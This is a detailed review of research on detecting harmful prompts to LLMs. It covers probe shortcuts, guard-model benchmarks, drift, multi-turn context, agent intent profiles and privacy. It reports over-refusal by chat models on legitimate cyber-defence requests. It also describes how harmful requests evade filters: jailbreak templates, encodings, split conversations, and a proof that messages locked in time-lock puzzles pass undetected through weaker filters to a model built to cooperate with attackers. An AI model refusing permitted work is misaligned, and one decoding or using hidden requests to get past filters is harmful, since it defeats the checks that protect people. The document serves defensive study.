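| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 points |

(Calculated from the rounded AUCs in the last row, the gap is nearer 17 points.) Judging by the random split, a malicious prompt on Llama would score below a harmless one 0.4% of the time. This happens 8.8% of the time when its dataset is held out of training, or 22 times as often.

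The averages hide large differences between datasets. The Llama probe caught 90.8% of AdvBench but only 42.8% of HarmBench, though both consist mainly of direct harmful requests. It caught 98.9% of a set of attacks hidden in the outputs of software tools, while the probe for the smallest Qwen model caught none of them. Even these results may overstate accuracy on unfamiliar queries, because a held-out dataset can closely resemble datasets in the training data. When Fomin held out AdvBench and HarmBench together, accuracy on the pair fell from 71.1% to 44.6%.

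Eleven of the 17 datasets are either entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so any feature that identifies one of these datasets also reveals the label of its prompts. A separate classifier used features of Llama's internal state to identify a prompt's dataset correctly 96.6% of the time. But single-label datasets can't be the whole explanation, since accuracy also fell by 12.5 points on five datasets that contain a real mixture of malicious and harmless prompts.

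To find out which features were shortcuts, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts an LLM's internal numbers into a much longer list of features, each of which ideally stands for one concept. The probe gives each feature a weight. Fomin retrained the probe without each dataset and compared the weights:

retention = smallest value, over all datasets, of (weight without that dataset ÷ weight with all datasets)

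A feature with a retention near 1 predicts harm about equally well whichever dataset is missing. Fomin classed a feature as a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5, meaning its weight fell by more than half when some dataset was absent. By this measure, 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features on Llama (28%) and 22 of the top 50 on Gemma (44%) were shortcuts. However, the share depends heavily on the cut-off, rising from 14% at 0.3 to 56% at 0.7.

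Fomin doesn't claim that these shortcuts cause the fall in accuracy. Removing the 14 shortcut features from the Llama probe changed its AUC by only 0.1 points, because other features carried much the same information. Seven standard remedies, including giving small datasets more weight and training the probe to hide a prompt's source, also failed. Their effects on held-out accuracy ranged from a loss of 1.75 points to a gain of 0.7.

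In the worst of the seven, Fomin deleted the 16 directions in Llama's activations that best identified which dataset a prompt came from. Detection of one set of malicious emails rose by 21.4 points, but detection of attacks in tool outputs fell by 34.4. Deleting 16 random directions changed almost nothing. Information about a prompt's source therefore seems to overlap with information about its harm, so a developer can't simply remove the first without losing some of the second.

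Fomin, who works for the security vendor Zenity, also reports that the paper's probes beat some rival products on several kinds of attack. The main finding is more credible than that comparison because it concerns a weakness in Fomin's own detectors.

### What the probes had learned

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, ran a harsher version of the test by training each probe on just one harmful dataset and one harmless one. Accuracy on unseen prompts from the same two datasets was always above 98%. One of the Llama-3.1-8B probes scored 99.4% on those prompts but detected only 7.5% of the prompts in HarmBench. A simple classifier that counts words and short phrases also scored above 95% on most of the same-dataset tests, so a high score on them doesn't require understanding what a prompt means.

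The researchers then asked GPT-4o to replace the harmful part of each prompt and keep the structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes recognised only 8% to 37% of these prompts as harmless. When GPT-4o rephrased the harmless prompts so that they no longer followed the typical wording of the harmful datasets, accuracy recovered to between 83% and 100%. The probes had evidently learned to recognise a way of phrasing instructions.

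Llorente-Saguer's results look much better than those of Wang and colleagues. A probe fitted to 100 AdvBench prompts and 100 Alpaca prompts, with the punctuation removed, separated HarmBench from Alpaca with an average AUC of 0.961 across 12 small models. The two studies differ in their training data and in which of the models' internal values the probes use, but much of the disagreement may come from how they measured performance. Wang and colleagues counted correct labels at a fixed threshold, whereas AUC depends only on the order of the scores. A detector can rank nearly every harmful prompt above the harmless ones and still miss them all if both groups' scores fall below the threshold.

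Resetting the threshold could then recover some of the loss. Fomin also found that the best threshold varied widely between held-out datasets. But an operator needs labelled examples of the new traffic to find the best threshold, and usually doesn't have them. Even with the threshold set to flag 1% of Alpaca prompts, Llorente-Saguer's probe caught only about 60% of HarmBench prompts.

### Commercial products and plain questions

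*The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) reports tests of several finished products rather than laboratory probes. The researchers ran the tests in January and February 2025 for the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), a French AI safety group. Their benchmark, BELLS, sorts prompts by how harmful the request is (harmless, borderline or harmful) and by whether the user asks directly or through a jailbreak.

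BELLS has 990 direct prompts, 330 at each level of harm, and the harmful ones are spread evenly over 11 categories. The researchers turned these into more than 5,000 adversarial variants by altering the characters, adding a fictional frame, or having another model refine the wording. They also gave the prompts to general-purpose LLMs, with a short instruction to answer 1 for harmful or 0 for benign.

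| System | Harmful, asked directly: flagged | Harmful, in a jailbreak: flagged | Harmless, asked directly: flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Guard | 0.2% | 79.9% | 0.0% |
| Prompt Guard | 4.9% | 54.5% | 0.6% |
| LangKit | 23.6% | 54.9% | 6.3% |
| Lakera Guard | 66.5% | 77.8% | 10.1% |
| NeMo | 86.2% | 79.5% | 18.9% |
| GPT-4 (general model) | 86.6% | 86.8% | 1.5% |

(The paper's summary table appears to have its two detection columns swapped. The order here matches its breakdown by type of harm.)

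LLM Guard flagged nothing in nine of the 11 categories, including hacking and weapons of mass destruction. The best specialised product, Nvidia's NeMo, was a general model, GPT-3.5, with elaborate instructions. GPT-4's lead may be slightly inflated because it also produced the first draft of the benchmark's labels. But the general models flagged at most 30% of harmful requests for expert advice, while Meta's Llama Guard 4 flagged 47%. This may be because their criteria for harm in that category differed from the benchmark's.

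Several of the products seemed to detect jailbreaks rather than harm. In an accompanying post, *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, the BELLS team reports that some flagged every question written in a jailbreak template, even a request for a hot chocolate recipe. LLM Guard did well on elaborate jailbreaks but caught none of the requests in some simple encodings.

One objection to testing LLM Guard and Prompt Guard on plain harmful questions is that they are meant to detect jailbreaks and prompt injections. Mariaccia and colleagues reply that a filter in a real product faces every kind of misuse, and that vendors should say clearly what theirs covers. This is a good reason for a buyer not to rely on such a filter alone, but it doesn't show that the filter is bad at detecting the attacks it was built for. The encoded prompts that went undetected are better evidence of that weakness.

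A commenter on the post also argued that flagging harmless questions in jailbreak templates does little damage, since "benign users don't use jailbreaks". The team answered that people also write convoluted prompts for honest reasons, such as fiction, and that a good detector should distinguish a pancake recipe from a bomb recipe in the same story.

BELLS-O, the newer benchmark, addresses the first objection by running each specialised product only on tasks it was built for. The best specialised products now miss few plain harmful questions, so the 2025 result is out of date on that point. On direct harmful requests, the specialised Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B caught 94.9% and the general model gpt-oss-120b caught 93.5%, a difference too small to be statistically significant. Both flagged almost none of the harmless requests, though Waibl and colleagues made this easier by leaving out borderline cases.

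Both specialised detectors and general models still have trouble with jailbreak templates. When harmless requests were put in these templates, the median false-positive rate was 50.4% for the specialised detectors and 14.2% for the general models. Lakera Guard caught 95.3% of the jailbreaks but also flagged 81.9% of the harmless requests. Newer and larger general models mostly raised fewer false alarms than their predecessors, but they rarely caught more attacks.

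### Harmless prompts that look harmful

Alarming words can mislead a detector just as an alarming format can. XSTest, a test set by Röttger and colleagues, includes 250 safe prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill a Python process, meaning to stop a running program. Wang and colleagues' probes flagged between 40% and 80% of these safe prompts.

Llorente-Saguer used XSTest to compare larger detectors, and set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of a harmless set, first Alpaca and then XSTest. Both columns below show ranges across the same three sets of harmful prompts.

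| Detector | Recall when harmless prompts are ordinary (Alpaca) | Recall when they look harmful (XSTest) |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 0.997–1.000 | 0.975–0.992 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.944–0.985 | 0.869–0.925 |
| ShieldGemma | 0.800–0.954 | 0.145–0.305 |

The harmful prompts and their scores didn't change. But Google's ShieldGemma, which has 9 billion weights, scored some of the safe XSTest prompts so high that keeping false alarms at 1% required a much higher threshold, and most of the harmful prompts fell below it. One per cent of the 250 safe prompts is only two or three, so the exact recall figures are unreliable. The overall decline is more reliable, because ShieldGemma's AUC, which uses all the prompts, also dropped from about 0.99 to between 0.76 and 0.86.

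WildGuard's results show that this failure is avoidable. Developers can reduce it by training on harmless examples that closely resemble harmful ones, as Chen did with Chinese legal questions. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report from the company Astroware AI, extends this method to every harmful subcategory in the company's written policy. For each one, an LLM generates matching harmless prompts that keep the topic and vocabulary but change the purpose. The alarming words then appear under both labels, so they no longer predict the label by themselves.

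The smaller HaloGuard model, with 0.8 billion weights, wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless prompts and missed 9.5% of harmful ones on average across seven benchmarks. Astroware reports that the model had a higher average F1 than any other open guard the company tested, including models with up to 27 billion weights. These are the vendor's own results, and the averages don't show how much of the improvement came from the matched prompts.

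### Other languages and informal spelling

Training data in several languages can create a new shortcut. Some attackers switch languages to get past filters, so a developer might translate harmful prompts into Hindi and Arabic but leave the harmless ones in English. The writing system then predicts the label as well as the full stop did in the toy example, and someone who asks for a recipe in Hindi may get a refusal. To address this, Astroware put both harmful and harmless prompts into 46 languages.

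In Fomin's test, the Llama probe caught only 55.8% of a set of multilingual jailbreaks when that set was left out of training. Language is unlikely to be the only cause, since the probe did even worse on English datasets such as HarmBench.

Chat models are sometimes more vulnerable in English than in languages with little training data. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) tested 61 configurations of chat models in 10 languages and found this pattern in 22 of them. It also traced some of the most extreme results to bad translations of the test prompts. The study measured how chat models responded to harmful requests, so it is only indirect evidence about separate detectors, which may have been trained on far less text in each language.

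Collecting labelled prompts in every language would be expensive. *CREST* (2025) describes a cheaper approach, which groups 100 languages by similarity and trains an encoder on 13 of them, one or two widely used languages from each group. The training prompts are machine translations of existing safety datasets, so they are unlikely to include local slang or insults missing from the originals.

Testing a detector in the product's language is more useful than averaging its results over many languages. *Inside AI Guardrails* (Sendín, 2026), a benchmark from the consultancy ML6, tested commercial detectors on 80,000 Dutch prompts, and the best reached an F1 of 0.845. The hardest cases included prompts with multilingual ambiguity, indirect requests, and messages from frustrated users, who presumably sound hostile without meaning harm.

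Informal spelling can lower accuracy because a detector processes text as tokens. A misspelt word may sound the same as the correct one but break into different tokens, and the training data may contain few examples of that combination. The users who generated hateful songs with Suno relied on this kind of misspelling.

There is less direct evidence on how everyday typing affects accuracy. *HaloGuard 1.0* warns that prompts written by LLMs tend to be cleaner and more uniform than real users' prompts, which makes a detector trained and tested on them look more accurate than it is. Astroware therefore modelled the style of its synthetic prompts on real text. Llorente-Saguer's comparison, in which WildGuard did so well, used only clean English, so it doesn't show how accurate WildGuard would be on prompts with abbreviations, typos or a mixture of two languages.

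### Change over time

Even a detector trained on a product's own traffic becomes outdated. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) arranged 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries by date, from February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month and left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

The researchers then had the detector label new prompts each week and retrained it on those labels as if they were correct. With the false-positive rate held at 0.1%, this reduced the share of missed jailbreaks from 4% to 0.3%, without any human labels after the first month. It worked as well as retraining on human labels.

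Self-labelling works only when jailbreaks change gradually. If this week's jailbreaks resemble last week's, the detector labels most of them correctly and learns their new features in time for the next change. When an entirely new method appears, the detector labels it harmless and then trains on that mistake. Piet and colleagues propose a separate check on the model's replies to find these missed jailbreaks.

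The researchers' figures may be optimistic. The jailbreaks came from collections of known jailbreaks, and the harmless queries came from a separate set of real conversations, so the detector may partly have learned to tell the sources apart. For some of the data, they simulated how jailbreaks spread by sampling them according to their popularity on a website. They also assumed that attackers didn't adapt to the detector.

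*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Chinese security company Sangfor updates a guard model that customers already use. The paper separates two kinds of change. In one, a familiar harm appears in an unfamiliar form, such as a dangerous request rewritten in classical Chinese. In the other, the form is ordinary but the harm is new to the detector, as when a bank noticed that the guard was letting through requests for help with gambling.

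New harms in ordinary language are difficult to spot because nothing about them looks like an attack. Sangfor's system searches for them by measuring how far each conversation lies from the training data:

novelty = average of (1 − cosine similarity) over the 10 nearest training examples

Cosine similarity measures how closely two embeddings agree, and it equals 1 when they point in the same direction. The system keeps conversations that score higher than 99% of the training examples score against the other training examples, and it groups similar conversations together. Once a group has 30 members, people decide whether it is a new harm, a harmless change in what users ask about, or noise. If they confirm a new harm, LLMs write about 4,000 new training examples, half of them harmless, and the guard is ready for release after retraining and checks.

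An update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work. The earlier manual process took 40 to 90 hours. In two months, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats without people taking over. These figures come from the company itself, and the update time is measured only from when somebody confirms the threat. A new harm can go undetected until enough similar conversations build up or a customer complains.

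A detector can also fail when the developer updates the model that computes its inputs. Embedding classifiers and activation probes both depend on such a model, and if an update changes what the model's numbers represent, the detector's old weights no longer fit them. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) found that minimal updates can silently break detectors built on embeddings. It recommends retraining the detector after every update and warns against relying on the detector's confidence scores to reveal a failure.

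Llorente-Saguer fitted a probe to the original version of Google's Gemma-3 and applied it to the version trained to follow instructions. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it caught 17.5% of harmful prompts, while a probe fitted to the instruction-trained version caught 75.1%. The difference in AUC was much smaller (0.922 versus 0.979). In the three other model families, the two probes' AUCs were within 0.01 of each other, so a developer who tested only those families would not have seen the problem.

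## When does the text of a query not reveal the user's intent?

Even a detector trained on every kind of query would make some errors, because two people can send the same words for opposite reasons. A detector given only the text has to treat both alike.

### A limit on every detector

Let p be the fraction of people sending a text x who are malicious. A detector that always flags x is wrong about the honest senders, who make up 1 − p of the total. One that never flags x is wrong about the malicious senders, who make up p. A detector could also flag x at random, with probability q:

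error rate on x = q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p

This is linear in q, so it is smallest at one end of q's range. A detector whose only input is x therefore has an error rate of at least min(p, 1 − p) on that text.

Suppose 1,000 people ask the same question about how a certain piece of malware survives a restart, and 950 of them are defenders and 50 are intruders. Letting everyone through makes 50 errors, flagging everyone makes 950, and tossing a coin makes about 500. The best possible error rate from the text alone is therefore 5%. A larger model might estimate the probability that a user is malicious more accurately, but it can't get below that limit.

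Some errors do more damage than others, so the policy with the fewest errors isn't always the best one. If helping an intruder is 19 times as bad as refusing a defender, flagging everyone and flagging no one do equal damage (50 × 19 = 950). A developer who thinks helping an intruder is even worse than that should flag everyone, which means refusing 950 defenders.

More information lowers the limit only if it changes the verdict for some senders. Suppose the product can identify accounts that belong to a company's security team, and 98% of the defenders and 10% of the intruders have such an account. Flagging everyone else stops 45 intruders and 19 defenders and lets five intruders through, which makes 24 errors instead of 50. But if only 90% of the defenders had such accounts, 95 defenders and 45 intruders would be without one. Letting everyone through would still make the fewest errors, and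 the limit would stay at 50.

*When Context Flips, Safety Breaks* (2026) comes close to testing this limit directly. It uses 24 scenarios in which an AI agent, an LLM that can use tools and take actions, proposes a normally safe action that has become harmful because circumstances changed. For example, deleting a backup would be harmful if the original had just been lost. Llama Guard 4 was given only the proposed action and caught none of the 24. An LLM judge that was also given the current circumstances caught them all. The two differ in more than context, since Llama Guard 4 also missed three of six openly harmful actions.

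### Knowledge of the product

Out of context, the phrase "I Deserve to Bleed" could come from someone at risk of self-harm. In a music application, though, nearly everyone who searches for it presumably wants similar songs, so p is close to zero, and a detector that could identify the phrase as a song title would almost never be wrong.

Since training can't keep up with every new song, Guo and colleagues give the detector context along with the query. It computes its verdict as F(x, D) instead of F(x), where x is the query and D is context that the system fetches for it, for example by retrieving similar labeled examples.

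A request can be harmful even if the detector recognises the song title in it. For example, a user might ask the application to write new lyrics encouraging self-harm, using the song as a model. The detector has to determine what the user wants done with the song, so exempting a list of phrases would work poorly.

### The user's purpose and authority

Security questions are a standard example of dual use, where the same information helps people protect a system or attack it. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 exchanges from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. All the requests were legitimate, so every refusal was a mistake. Three chat models from 2024 refused 12.2% of the requests overall. They refused 43.8% of those about hardening a system and 34.3% of those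 about analysing malware, but none about reading logs.

The models refused students' prompts more often when they included a sign of authorisation, such as a mention of the competition or the defending team. They refused 21.8% of these prompts, compared with 11.6% of the rest. When the researchers reworded refused prompts to remove these signs, the refusal rate on the same tasks fell to 13.7%. That is weaker evidence than it looks, because if they retried only the refused prompts, the rate could not have risen. The paper also reports a 50% refusal rate for prompts with both attack vocabulary and a claim of authorisation, but judging by its averages, that figure seems to rest on about ten exchanges.

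Campbell and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned to associate such claims with jailbreaks. Whether that suspicion is reasonable depends on who makes the claims:

odds of malice after the claim = odds before × P(claim | malicious) / P(claim | honest)

Suppose half of the 50 intruders say they are authorised, but only a tenth of the 950 defenders do. Then 25 intruders and 95 defenders make the claim, and 21% of them are malicious, compared with 5% of the whole group. The claim is therefore evidence of malicious intent, even though 79% of the people making it are telling the truth. None of the competition's prompts came from intruders, so its data can't show the real ratio.

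The ratio also changes with the product's behaviour. If claiming to be a defender reliably gets answers, intruders will learn to claim it too. A claim that takes no effort to make is therefore weak evidence, and it gets weaker as products rely on it more.

A stated purpose can still help a product choose a useful answer. If a user says they are writing a rule to detect malware, the product can help with that rule, whoever they are. *Useless but Safe?* (2026) proposes a test of how well chat models use such explanations. The test compares conversations where the user explains a harmless purpose with ones where the user only pushes back, to separate the effect of the explanation from that of persistence.

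Under Anthropic's published guidance for Claude, a claimed role can make a borderline request more credible, such as when someone who says they are a doctor asks about maximum doses. Claude usually can't verify the claim, so it may refuse if helping would do too much harm were the claim false, even if the person is honest. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) argues against refusing by topic alone and proposes rating a request on several dimensions of how much the help would favour attack or defence. Neither approach reveals the user's purpose, but both can limit the damage from misjudging it. A product can also verify who the user is before giving the riskiest answers.

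### Earlier turns of the conversation

A user can spread one harmful aim over several messages. Each message might ask for a harmless-looking part of a forbidden procedure, or the subject might move in small steps from an ordinary question to a harmful one. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, define this risk for conversations that break a policy as a whole:

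highest score of any turn read alone < τ

highest score of any turn read with its history ≥ θ

Here τ is the threshold for single turns and θ is the threshold for the conversation. Lowering τ could catch some of these conversations, but it would also raise more false alarms. If a detector wrongly flags 5% of harmless messages, and these errors are independent, it will flag 34% of harmless eight-message conversations (1 − 0.95^8).

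Qiu and Li (2026), in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, tested the same detector with and without the history. It flags a text if its embedding lies sufficiently closer to typical harmful examples than to typical harmless ones. In the harmful conversations, users spread coded instructions over several turns. About half of the harmless conversations contained alarming words but had innocent goals. The researchers counted a conversation as flagged if the detector flagged any of its turns, which gives these counts:

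| What the detector reads | Harmful conversations missed (of 568) | Harmless conversations flagged (of 328) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current message only | 36 | 168 | 77.2% |
| All the user's messages so far | 24 | 72 | 89.3% |

The history reduced both kinds of error, but the detector still flagged more than a fifth of the harmless conversations. A conventional classifier using the same embeddings flagged every conversation, with or without the history. Qiu and Li chose both detectors' thresholds using complete prompts, and those thresholds may not suit a conversation's short opening messages.

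Reading the whole history again at every turn also takes longer as the conversation grows. Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *DeepContext*, avoid this by giving the detector a memory. An encoder turns each new message into an embedding, and a small network uses it to update a running state of 2,048 numbers:

new state = (1 − z) × old state + z × proposed state

For each number in the state, the network computes a z between 0 and 1 that determines how much of the old value to replace. The detector then evaluates the new message together with the updated state. This took 19 ms per turn.

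On 210 multi-turn jailbreaks and 800 harmless conversations, DeepContext had an F1 of 0.84, and the best of nine other detectors had 0.67. Albrethsen and colleagues also tested four LLM-based detectors with the full conversation and with only its last five turns. None did better with the full conversation, and Llama Guard 4 did worse, with an F1 of 0.42 instead of 0.51. The researchers think long stretches of harmless text dilute the signs of an attack.

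Albrethsen and colleagues work for Highflame, a company that develops such detectors, and their test may favour a detector with memory. The jailbreaks had a median of seven turns and the harmless conversations four, so the number of turns is a clue to whether a conversation is a jailbreak. Most of the jailbreaks also came from different datasets than the harmless conversations, and some of those datasets supplied other examples for DeepContext's training.

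Mishra and colleagues show that conversation length can be misleading. In CoSafe, an existing set of conversations, every harmful conversation has three user turns and every harmless one has a single turn, so counting turns gives a perfect AUC of 1. The researchers built a new synthetic test in which every conversation has eight user turns and each harmful one is paired with a harmless one on the same topic. Given the full transcripts, small versions of Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard both had an AUC of about 1 on this test.

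On 972 three-turn conversations with human-written attacks, Qwen3Guard had an AUC of 0.997, Llama Guard 3 had 0.695, and a small detector that Mishra and colleagues had trained only on synthetic conversations had 0.919. Qwen3Guard's result is hard to reconcile with Albrethsen and colleagues' finding that a larger version caught only 36% of multi-turn jailbreaks. However, their jailbreaks were usually longer, and the 36% figure is recall, which depends on the threshold, unlike AUC. Both tests have the weakness that their harmful and harmless conversations came from different collections.

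Activation probes need training on conversations too. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) found that an LLM's internal representation of harm shifts during a conversation and often doesn't match the one learned from single prompts. But harmful and harmless conversations become easier to separate as they go on, which should help a probe trained on whole conversations. None of these methods can detect a task that a user splits across sessions or accounts.

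### The application's job

A security team may want its AI agent to analyse a prompt injection, but a travel-planning agent that obeyed the same injection would be malfunctioning. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (Copty, Haiby and colleagues, Microsoft, November 2026) tested whether a detector performs better when given the agent's purpose.

Their benchmark has 887 samples spread over 35 invented agents, and each sample has one of four labels. A benign request fits the agent's job, and an out-of-scope request is an honest one that doesn't. An abusive request deliberately tries to use the agent for something else, and a malicious one has an explicit attack goal, such as stealing data. The researchers fixed each sample's agent, action and label before an LLM wrote the text. A second LLM checked whether the text fitted the plan. This review and automatic checks removed 113 of the original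 1,000 samples. People then reviewed 100 of the remaining samples and found 98 correctly labelled.

The same LLM, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, classified every sample under three conditions. In the first, it received only the request, the conversation history and any tool outputs. In the second, it also received the organisation's policy, a description of the agent's role and the agent's configuration. In the third, an intent profile replaced those three documents. An LLM had extracted the profile from them, and it listed the agent's purpose, permitted tasks, rules for tools, limits on data and prohibited behaviour. Where the documents conflicted, the organisation's policy took priority over the role description, which took priority over the configuration.

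| F1 | All four (macro) | Malicious | Abusive | Out-of-scope | Benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input only | 43% | 41% | 70% | 2% | 60% |
| Input and raw background | 45% | 50% | 57% | 8% | 64% |
| Input and intent profile | 79% | 72% | 86% | 76% | 82% |

Macro-F1, the plain average of the four F1 scores, rose by two points with the raw background and by another 34 with the profile. Repeatedly resampling the 35 agents gave a 95% confidence interval of 29.5 to 39 points for the second gain.

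The raw background contained the documents the profile was based on, so the classifier had the facts it needed. Its main mistake was labeling out-of-scope requests benign. Switching to the profile reduced the share of out-of-scope samples mislabeled this way by 56 percentage points. With the raw documents, the classifier has to find the relevant rules, resolve conflicts and work out what the agent shouldn't do while also judging the request. With the profile, those steps are already done and the boundaries are explicit.

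Extra text can also bias a detector. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) found that adding harmless Wikipedia documents made guard models more likely to label a query "safe". They raised fewer false alarms on safe queries but also missed more unsafe ones.

The 34-point gain may partly reflect how Copty and colleagues built the benchmark. The same LLM, Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1, extracted the profiles and checked which samples fitted their labels. The profiles and the remaining samples may therefore reflect the same assumptions about where an agent's job ends.

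A second experiment used AgentDojo, a benchmark from other researchers that checks automatically whether an attack succeeded. The detector had to identify the successful attacks among 10,536 completed runs, nearly all of which involved an attack. Its AUC was 0.843 without background, 0.897 with the agent's raw configuration and 0.949 with a profile. The raw configuration gave about half the improvement that the profile did, so raw background doesn't always fail as it did in the first experiment.

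A profile should also help chat products with a narrow purpose. Uber's list of permitted requests works much like a profile, and it too helped most with harmless requests outside the application's scope. A general-purpose chatbot has much less to gain, because almost any harmless request is within its scope. Because a profile describes the application and not the user, it can't separate the 950 defenders from the 50 intruders if the chatbot is allowed to answer security questions.

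Speed is another open question. The system needs to extract an agent's profile only once, unless the agent or its policies change, but in the experiment a large LLM judged every request. Copty and colleagues expect that a smaller, faster model could judge requests using the profile, but they haven't tested this.

### Privacy

A song catalogue or an intent profile can improve a detector without revealing anything about the user. Earlier turns in the conversation contain personal information, but a chatbot usually needs them anyway to write its reply. Using them for detection reduces privacy further only if the operator keeps them longer or sends them to another company's detector.

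*Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* (2026) studies picture stories whose hateful meaning emerges only over several image requests. It recommends that providers store the user's inputs in order and judge their combined meaning before making each new image. An image generator that handles each request separately would have to start storing users' requests.

Mishra and colleagues' system records people, places and other details from the conversation and weights them by sensitivity. This helps it detect when individually harmless facts about a person could together be used to identify or target them. The drawback is that the system must also compile a file of these facts about the person.

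Albrethsen and colleagues suggest that organisations could monitor DeepContext's running state instead of storing and reading long text logs. The state is a list of 2,048 numbers, which is harder to read than a transcript. But it is derived from the user's messages, and the paper doesn't test how much of them someone could reconstruct from it.

Proving authority can require the most personal information, such as a name, an employer or a professional licence. *πCreds* (2026) describes a way to reveal less. An LLM examines data from the user's own accounts and produces a credential that contains only its conclusion, for example that the user works in computer security. The product can check that the right LLM ran on data from approved sources without seeing the data or the user's passwords. The LLM's conclusion can still be wrong, and someone who works in security can have a malicious purpose.

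## What can be hidden from a filter weaker than the model it guards?

A detector can fail even when a request contains everything needed to judge it, because extracting that information may take more computation than the detector has available. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, for certain LLMs, no fast filter can catch requests hidden this way. A filter here is any detector outside the model that blocks prompts or replies. The proof assumes that a standard kind of cryptographic puzzle is as hard as experts believe.

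Suppose a filter has 5 ms to check each prompt, and the model behind it computes for 10 seconds. If a hidden message takes 5 seconds of computation to read, the model has time to read it, but a filter running at the same speed can do only 0.1% of that computation.

### Innocent prompts, efficient filters and locked messages

The theorem starts with an innocent prompt source, a program that represents ordinary users by writing prompts to which the model gives harmless answers. Its prompts must vary widely, because there would be nowhere to hide a message if the source always wrote "hello".

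In this setting, an efficient filter runs much faster than the model. Its developers can train it on real data and on the model's answers to any prompts they try, but in use it can't read the model's weights or internal values. It must also let nearly all innocent prompts through, because otherwise it could succeed by blocking everything.

Two sources of prompts are computationally indistinguishable to a filter if it can't tell them apart noticeably better than by guessing. In terms of error rates:

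recall on disguised prompts − false-positive rate on innocent prompts ≤ δ

Here δ is very small, so a filter that flags 1% of innocent prompts catches only about 1% of the disguised ones. Changing the threshold doesn't help, because the two rates stay nearly equal and the AUC stays close to 0.5.

A time-lock puzzle is a way to lock a message quickly so that unlocking it takes a set amount of computation. In the version that Rivest, Shamir and Wagner introduced in 1996, the key to the message comes from squaring a number r over and over, keeping only the remainder after division by n each time:

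key = r^(2^t) mod n

The number of squarings is t, and n is the product of two secret prime numbers. Suppose r = 2, t = 10 and n = 77. Squaring 2 ten times modulo 77 gives 4, 16, 25, 9 and so on, ending at 16. Someone who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can skip most of this work. They divide the exponent, 2^10 = 1,024, by 6 × 10 = 60, which leaves a remainder of 4, and compute 2^4 = 16.

In a real puzzle, n is far too large to factor quickly, and t can be in the millions. Extra chips don't help much, because each squaring needs the result of the one before. Nobody has proved that no faster method exists, but cryptographers haven't found one in decades of work.

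### How the proof works

1. The attacker locks a harmful request in a time-lock puzzle. This is quick, because the attacker chose the primes. The result looks like a string of random digits.
2. A program that writes text chooses its words partly at random. The attacker runs the innocent prompt source with the locked string in place of its random numbers, so the prompt that comes out reads like any other innocent prompt.
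3. To recognise the disguised prompt, the filter would have to tell the locked string from truly random digits. A filter that could do this quickly would also be a quick way to attack the puzzle, which contradicts the assumption that no such method exists.
4. The model works back from the words of the prompt to the numbers that produced them, unlocks the request and answers it.

Ball and colleagues build the model in the last step by modifying an existing LLM. The modified model behaves exactly like the original on almost every innocent prompt, so testing it with ordinary prompts would probably not reveal the change.

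The theorem rules out only filters that take fewer than roughly t^ε steps, where t is the number of steps the puzzle takes and ε is a constant between 0 and 1 that the proof doesn't specify. If ε were ½ and the puzzle took 100 million steps, the theorem would cover filters that take up to about 10,000 steps. A filter with 1/2,000 of the model's time could take 50,000 steps, so the theorem wouldn't cover it. The example of 5 ms and 10 seconds therefore illustrates the gap but doesn't prove that a 5 ms filter must fail.

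Ball and colleagues also prove two versions of this result in which even a filter that takes longer to run than the model can't find the hidden requests. In one, the attacker and the model share a secret key. In the other, anyone can encrypt a message with the model's public key, and the model decrypts it with a secret key. Both versions require someone to have built the model to cooperate with attackers.

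### What this means for real products

The theorem proves that vulnerable models exist, not that every model is vulnerable. Developers don't train ordinary LLMs to recover random numbers from a prompt and unlock messages hidden in those numbers. Ball and colleagues accept that their model's behavior may be contrived, but they reply that weaknesses which first looked artificial have often led to real attacks, such as the 2016 theft of more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum blockchain.

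Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) describes a later experiment that gives some direct evidence that the gap matters in practice. Researchers got harmful requests past the filters of Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok by disguising them in a way that the models could interpret but the filters couldn't. The researchers needed neither a time-lock puzzle nor a specially built model. However, a developer can train a filter to recognise a particular disguise, or have it flag any text it can't interpret. Neither remedy would work against the prompts in the theorem, because they look completely ordinary.

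Ordinary users don't hide requests in puzzles, so the theorem has little bearing on most of a detector's mistakes. Many of those come from missing facts rather than a lack of computing time, as with "I Deserve to Bleed". A short song search also contains too few random choices to hide much of a message.

The theorem also assumes the filter is the only safeguard. Anthropic uses classifiers alongside safety training, access controls and later monitoring, so its model may refuse a hidden request that the filter has let through. If the model complies and answers in plain words, a check on the reply could still catch it, so the attacker would need to disguise the reply as well.

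### Replies whose harm is hard to recognise

Ball and colleagues' result on output filters rests on different assumptions. The filter reads both the prompt and the reply and may use more computation than the model, but it lacks access to a "harmfulness oracle", an imaginary judge that knows the consequences of every reply. Their example is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly steering the company away from certain kinds of clients.

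Given any LLM whose replies vary enough, one can construct a second LLM that hides locked messages in its replies, and a new oracle that rates each reply by what its message contains. No efficient filter can tell these replies from those of the original LLM, even though the oracle rates them as harmful.

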